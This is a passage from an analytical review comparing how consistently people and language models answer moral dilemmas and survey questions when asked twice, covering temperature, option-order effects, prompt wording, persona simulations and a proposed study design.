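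Temperature could explain much of the gap on the Reddit posts. Suppose that at temperature 1 GPT-4.1 split its verdicts 70–30 on 12% of the posts and 90–10 on another 35%, and never varied on the rest. By the odds rule, its disagreement would be 2.6% at temperature 0.4, matching the table, and 11% at temperature 1, the same as the human average over all six kidney pairs. The true mix of posts is unknown, and other mixes would give a smaller increase.

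Reshuffling also matters, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the chance that it chooses patient A when A is listed first, and p<sub>2</sub> the chance when A is listed second. If each order is equally common, then

$$D_{\text{reshuffled}} = D_{\text{fixed}} + \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{2}$$

where D<sub>fixed</sub> is the average disagreement when the order stays the same. A gap of 20 percentage points between p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> adds only 2 points. But a model that picks the first patient 95% of the time, whoever it is, has a disagreement of 9.5% with a fixed order and 50% with a reshuffled one.

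In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the order in which two wrongs are presented can have a large effect on which one a model judges worse. They gave five models short descriptions of two wrongs, each violating a different moral value, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was morally worse. They used six sets of pairs, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. For each model and set, they checked whether the choices fitted a consistent ranking of the values. In 26 of the 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or where the choices failed to form one. For Grok, in one set, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second mildest.

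A single close pair can change a ranking, so this doesn't mean that most verdicts flipped. Wasson and colleagues point out that people are also subject to order effects. The human kidney figures already include any such effect, but the model figures in the table leave it out.

Having more than two verdict categories makes the models look less consistent. With only two, at fault or not at fault, the Reddit figures would probably fall to about 1–4%.

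The gap between people and models is smaller in some studies that use rating scales. Rehren's participants changed their rating on a seven-point scale 48% of the time. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* also used a seven-point scale for its least consistent question, on which two ratings from the median model configuration would differ at least 37% of the time. The comparison is rough because that paper's questions were about responsibility in healthcare, not sacrificial dilemmas.

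### Whether a second sample is a second answer

Even with identical questions, a researcher would have to decide whether the human and model scores measure the same thing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, requires a retest to take place "on separate occasions". A person's mood and distractions change from one day to another, but two new conversations with an unchanged model are just as separate if they start in the same second as if they start a week apart.

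The best reason to treat a resample as a retest is practical, since someone who gets one answer from a doctor or a chatbot may want to know how likely a second answer is to differ. The two-answer disagreement gives that probability in both cases, whether the variation comes from tiredness or from a random number generator.

Memory makes it harder to compare people with models, because it lowers the human reversal rate but does not affect a model's answer to a fresh query. If 30% of the participants in the sacrificial-dilemma study had simply repeated an answer they remembered, the other 70% would have produced all the reversals, and their reversal rate would be 20%, compared with 14% for all participants.

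Real changes of view raise the human reversal rate, whereas memory lowers it. Rehren's data suggest that lasting changes account for about 22% of the variance in rating shifts between sessions. If they caused the same share of the reversals, fluctuation alone would produce a rate of about 11%, rather than the published 14%. Correcting for memory as well would bring the rate to about 16%, but this is close to the published figure only because of the assumption that 30% of people remembered their answers. Depending on how many actually did, 14% could be too high or too low as an estimate of pure fluctuation.

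A model's parameters don't change between two queries, so researchers can study reconsideration separately by changing how much the model reasons. Madur compared each model's most common verdict with reasoning off, or at its minimum, to its most common verdict with reasoning on. The two differed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Human retest figures include a similar effect when people think longer the second time, and it is hard to separate out.

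Circumstances also change much more between the two answers for people than for models. A model given the same prompt twice has exactly the same input, while a person answers the second time after a week of other experiences, a small part of which may affect the verdict without being a reason for it. The closest equivalent for a model is probably a change to the prompt that is irrelevant to the dilemma.

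Such changes can have large effects. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions, word for word, from the user's message to the system message, a separate block of text that sets up the conversation. This changed 22.5% of verdicts on 100 unedited posts. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated, and the researchers balanced the sample across four kinds of verdict, so it had fewer easy posts than the full collection. Even so, both rates are several times the rate at which verdicts differed between identical prompts.

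The other questions in a survey can also affect an answer. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated items in groups of ten, and each item appeared alongside different items. On a scale from −10 to 10, moral ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of 0.75 points for Mistral-Large 3 and 2.06 points for Qwen2.5 32B. The average rating for each item was still very reliable, because ratings varied far more between items than within any one item.

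*Large Language Model Psychometrics*, the review of psychological testing for models, concludes that reliability needs "a fundamental shift in perspective" when the respondent is a model. According to the review, researchers who treat a model as a single individual usually test it with small changes to the questions or the order of the options. Depending on the changes, this may be closer to a human retest than repeating an identical prompt is.

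### A setting that people do not have

Researchers choose the temperature when they test a model, a setting people don't have. Costa and colleagues score a model's moral robustness by how little its ratings vary between repeats, and this score grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. A claim that a model is more consistent than people is therefore incomplete unless it gives the temperature. If a verdict depends on one token and only two labels are likely, a researcher can change the temperature to move the model's disagreement between repeats of a question from almost zero to close to 50%, and so match nearly any human figure in that range.

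Not every comparison is arbitrary. Costa and colleagues could read the probabilities of five OpenAI models, and the ranking of those models by robustness was the same at every temperature they studied. There is also a better case for using temperature 1 than other settings to represent a model, because it leaves the computed probabilities unchanged. But some developers may have trained their models to be more decisive than others, so temperature 1 isn't a natural counterpart to a person's state of mind.

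Temperature hardly affects a model's answers when the model is almost certain. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and the open model Llama 3.3 70B to rate how able someone is, based on a sentence containing "even" or "only". They ran each prompt through the model 20 times at temperature 1. The model gave every "only" sentence the top rating of 5 on every run, while people's ratings of these sentences averaged 4.31. On a subset of the sentences, the model's ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. By the odds rule, a rating with a probability of 99.99% at temperature 1 still has a probability of 99% at temperature 2, which could explain this stability.

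Brousse and Radpour conclude that sampling one model many times is not equivalent to sampling many people. They regard the spread between runs as noise around one fixed judgment, and the spread between people as reflecting real differences in how they interpret the sentence. Their own comparison depends on this distinction because each participant completed only one version of the survey. The human spread therefore measures differences between people, not how often any of them would have changed an answer.

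"One fixed judgment" doesn't describe every case, since a model that says "push" in half of its answers to the footbridge question has no single judgment for the noise to surround. But the warning about sample size is right. The published figures show how different the two kinds of spread are:

| Questions | Same respondent asked twice | Two different respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial kidney pairs, people | 18–21% | 40–50% |
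| Reddit conflicts, models | 3–9% | 29% |

A researcher who compared repeated samples from one model with single answers from many people would be comparing 3–9% with 40–50%, which would make people look even less consistent than they are.

Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough correction for difficulty, because easy questions lower both. The ratio is 40–45% for people and averages about 19% for the models. This is some evidence that the models were steadier than people relative to how contested the questions were. However, temperature also distorts the ratio. Suppose one model favours blaming the narrator by 70–30 at temperature 1 and another favours clearing the narrator by the same margin. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 cuts each model's disagreement with itself from 42% to 19%, but raises their disagreement with each other from 58% to 81%.

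### Close calls

People and models both change their answers mostly on close calls. This holds for people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas and kidney pairs, and for models' verdicts on the Reddit conflicts and Huang's dilemmas.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If a close call is defined as a question whose verdict probability p is near 50%, repeated answers will often differ, because two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The finding is informative only when researchers measure closeness in some other way, as Keswani and colleagues did for people and Huang did for models.

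Inconsistent answers also came with signs of effort in both people and models. On the controversial kidney pairs, answers that departed from a participant's usual choice tended to take longer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched the written reasoning of three models for a comparable sign: passages that check a conclusion against the facts or weigh another reading. When one model's reasoning about a post contained such a passage, the other models' reasoning about the same post did too 85% of the time. Posts that prompted these passages under all three instruction formats got the same verdict across formats only 38% of the time, compared with 76% for posts that never prompted them. In both cases, longer deliberation seems to be a symptom of a hard question, and it did not make the answers more consistent.

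Questions that are close calls for people are not necessarily close calls for models. Most people clearly oppose pushing the man off the footbridge, yet OpenAI's reasoning models were split. A benchmark of questions people find hard could therefore make models look consistent just because those questions are easy for models, and the reverse is equally possible.

### People and their simulations asked twice

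Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, come closest to asking people and a model the same questions twice, although few of their questions are about moral dilemmas. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later.

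In the current version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about each participant and told it to answer as that person. In some simulations they supplied only the interview, and in others they added survey answers, except the ones it had to predict. They ran the simulations of 200 participants twice with identical settings.

| Questions | People, two weeks apart | Simulations from interviews | Simulations from interviews and surveys |
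|---|---|---|---|
| 150 General Social Survey questions | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| 44 personality items | 42% | 8% | 9% |
| Choices in five economic games | 47% | 11% | 13% |
| Outcome questions in the experiments | not reported | 22% | 23% |

The figures measure how often two answers to the same question differed. On the survey and personality questions, people changed their answers four to five times as often as the simulations did. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because the questions and categories were the same for both.

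Participants gave their own views, though, while the model predicted what each participant would say. If a participant would choose "yes" 60% of the time, two of her answers would differ 48% of the time, but the most accurate prediction would be "yes" every time. A simulation that always gives the most likely answer is therefore more consistent than the person, even if it has perfect information about her. Each simulation also received the same transcript both times, whereas participants answered two weeks apart. The gap is good evidence that these simulations don't reproduce human inconsistency, but it doesn't show how consistently Claude Opus 5.5 would answer moral questions when answering as itself.

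The experiments would have been the most relevant part, because one of them tested how perceived intent affects the blame people assign. The simulations were least consistent in the experiments, but the figure for human consistency is missing. The participants took the experiments in both sessions, so the researchers could probably calculate it.

### Scoring a model against people's own consistency

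Park and colleagues repeated the survey mainly to set a fair standard for the simulations' accuracy. The best prompted simulation matched 72.8% of participants' survey answers, while the participants themselves matched only 79.5% of their earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 92%.

That ratio makes weak predictors look better than they are. Always choosing the most popular answer to each question, with no information about the individual, was right 59.3% of the time, which would score 75%. Random guessing would score 44%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most popular answer's accuracy and the participants' own consistency a simulation closes. The best simulation closes 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points, or 67%. A simulation that used only demographic facts, such as age and political party, closes about 5%.

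The accuracy of predicting a person's verdicts can also exceed that person's retest agreement, because a predictor can always give the person's usual verdict, while a single earlier answer may be an unusual one. On the yes-or-no survey questions, participants repeated their answers 88.4% of the time. If each person's probability of answering yes to a given question stays fixed, the best possible predictor would be right between 88% and 94% of the time, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across people and questions.

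The kidney predictors that Sheraz and colleagues trained show how misleading the ratio can be for moral verdicts. They were right about as often as participants repeated their own answers to the six repeated pairs in Study Two, so the ratio would be about 100%, which suggests no room for improvement. But always giving each participant's usual verdict would have been right 93% of the time on those pairs, so the predictors could still have improved if the other pairs were about as hard.

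For correlations there is an established correction, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{people}} \times r_{\text{model}}}}$$

Here r<sub>people</sub> is the correlation between people's two sets of answers, and r<sub>model</sub> is the correlation between two runs of the simulation. On survey questions with ordered answers, the best simulation's correlation with participants was 0.64. Participants' retest correlation was 0.76 and the simulation's was about 0.98, so the divisor is 0.86. The corrected correlation is 0.74, and nearly all of the increase is due to inconsistency in participants' answers.

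The correction treats everything that lowers the retest correlation as noise. If some participants changed their views during the two weeks, their first answers were more reliable than 0.76 implies, and the corrected figure is too high. If many remembered their first answers, the corrected figure is too low. Correcting a model's moral accuracy in this way therefore involves the same uncertainty about memory and change as comparing the raw figures.

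### Consistent and wrong

A program that answers "wrong" to every moral question would be perfectly reliable, with a two-answer disagreement of zero, but it would misjudge every permissible act.

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers can make a model's verdicts much more consistent while making them less accurate. Suppose one model gives the correct verdict on a question 60% of the time and another gives it 40% of the time. With 101 answers from each, the first model's majority verdict is correct 98% of the time and the second's only 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure would give a different majority verdict just 4% of the time for either model.

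Comparing different models can reveal errors that sampling one model repeatedly does not. If every Reddit conflict has one correct verdict, at least one of any two differing verdicts is wrong. Each model's disagreement with itself therefore implies an error rate of at least 1–4%, depending on the model. Two different models disagreed on 29% of the posts, so on average at least 14% of their verdicts must be wrong.

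Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found the same pattern in a non-moral task. They asked nine open models, up to 20 times each, to estimate how likely a traveller would be to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination. Each model's top choices stabilised after a few repetitions, but different models had very different top choices. Llama models of different sizes named the same top five less than 13% of the time. Although each model's estimates were repeatable, they can't all be good estimates of where people fly.

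In Park and colleagues' economic games, the simulations repeated their own choices 87–89% of the time, while people repeated theirs only 53% of the time. But the simulations predicted a participant's choices no better than the average choice of the whole sample. Participants' own earlier choices were better predictors, even though they were inconsistent.

Psychologists call the second quality validity, meaning that a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) assesses reliability and validity separately for tests of sexism, racism and morality. It assesses reliability by checking whether answers stay the same when the question takes a different form or the order of options is reversed, and validity partly by checking whether scores on related tests correlate. Wasson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that a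 model whose choices don't fit any ranking of moral values can't have been weighing those values against each other, although choices that do fit a ranking could still come from a process unrelated to morality.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have put the same moral questions to people on two occasions and to models many times. Two come fairly close. One, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), compared several models with human preferences about kidney patients. The models weighted the patients' features quite differently from people, and they rarely expressed indecision even when they could ask for a coin flip. In the earlier experiment that offered people a coin flip, they chose it in about 30% of their votes. This suggests that models pick a side on pairs of patients that many people would leave to chance, but it doesn't show how often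 either group would pick the same side again.

Wasson and colleagues modelled their test on a study in which Regenwetter and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between moral violations. They calculated the models' choice probabilities from the first token, which is equivalent to asking each question an unlimited number of times. In 28 of the 60 combinations of model, set and order, the choices fitted a ranking, but the model followed that ranking less than 90% of the time on at least one pair. Two answers to such a pair would differ more than 18% of the time. Wasson and colleagues compared their results with the human study using rankings, not disagreement rates. Converting both data sets to disagreement rates would be a useful start, but the comparison would cover only models that could not reason before answering.

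A proper comparison would need about 60 questions with two answer options each, ranging from obvious cases to close calls and worded the same for people and models. Researchers should choose the questions after piloting them with both groups, because questions selected only for dividing people may be easy for models. Each time a question is presented, they would randomize the names and the order of the options, using the same procedure for both groups.

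About 300 people would answer twice, a week apart, and see some of the questions twice within a session. This would measure the average disagreement on each question with a standard error of about two percentage points, and the repeats within a session would help separate quick fluctuation from slower change. At the end, participants would say which questions they recognised and whether they had changed their mind for a reason. Their reports would be imperfect, but they would give a rough estimate of the effect of memory, which is currently a guess.

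Each model would answer every question 100 times in fresh conversations, for a total of only 6,000 replies per model and setting. The researchers would collect half the replies a week after the rest to check whether the provider had changed anything. They would test models with and without reasoning, at temperature 1 where the service allows it and at several lower temperatures.

The analysis should treat each model as one respondent and compare it with the 300 individual people rather than with their average. Participants in the kidney study ranged from never changing an answer on the hard pairs to splitting their answers evenly, so a very steady model might still be within the human range. The researchers should also report results for each question before averaging them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all sets and both orders, four of the five models seemed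 to share almost the same ranking of values, but for three of them the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set.
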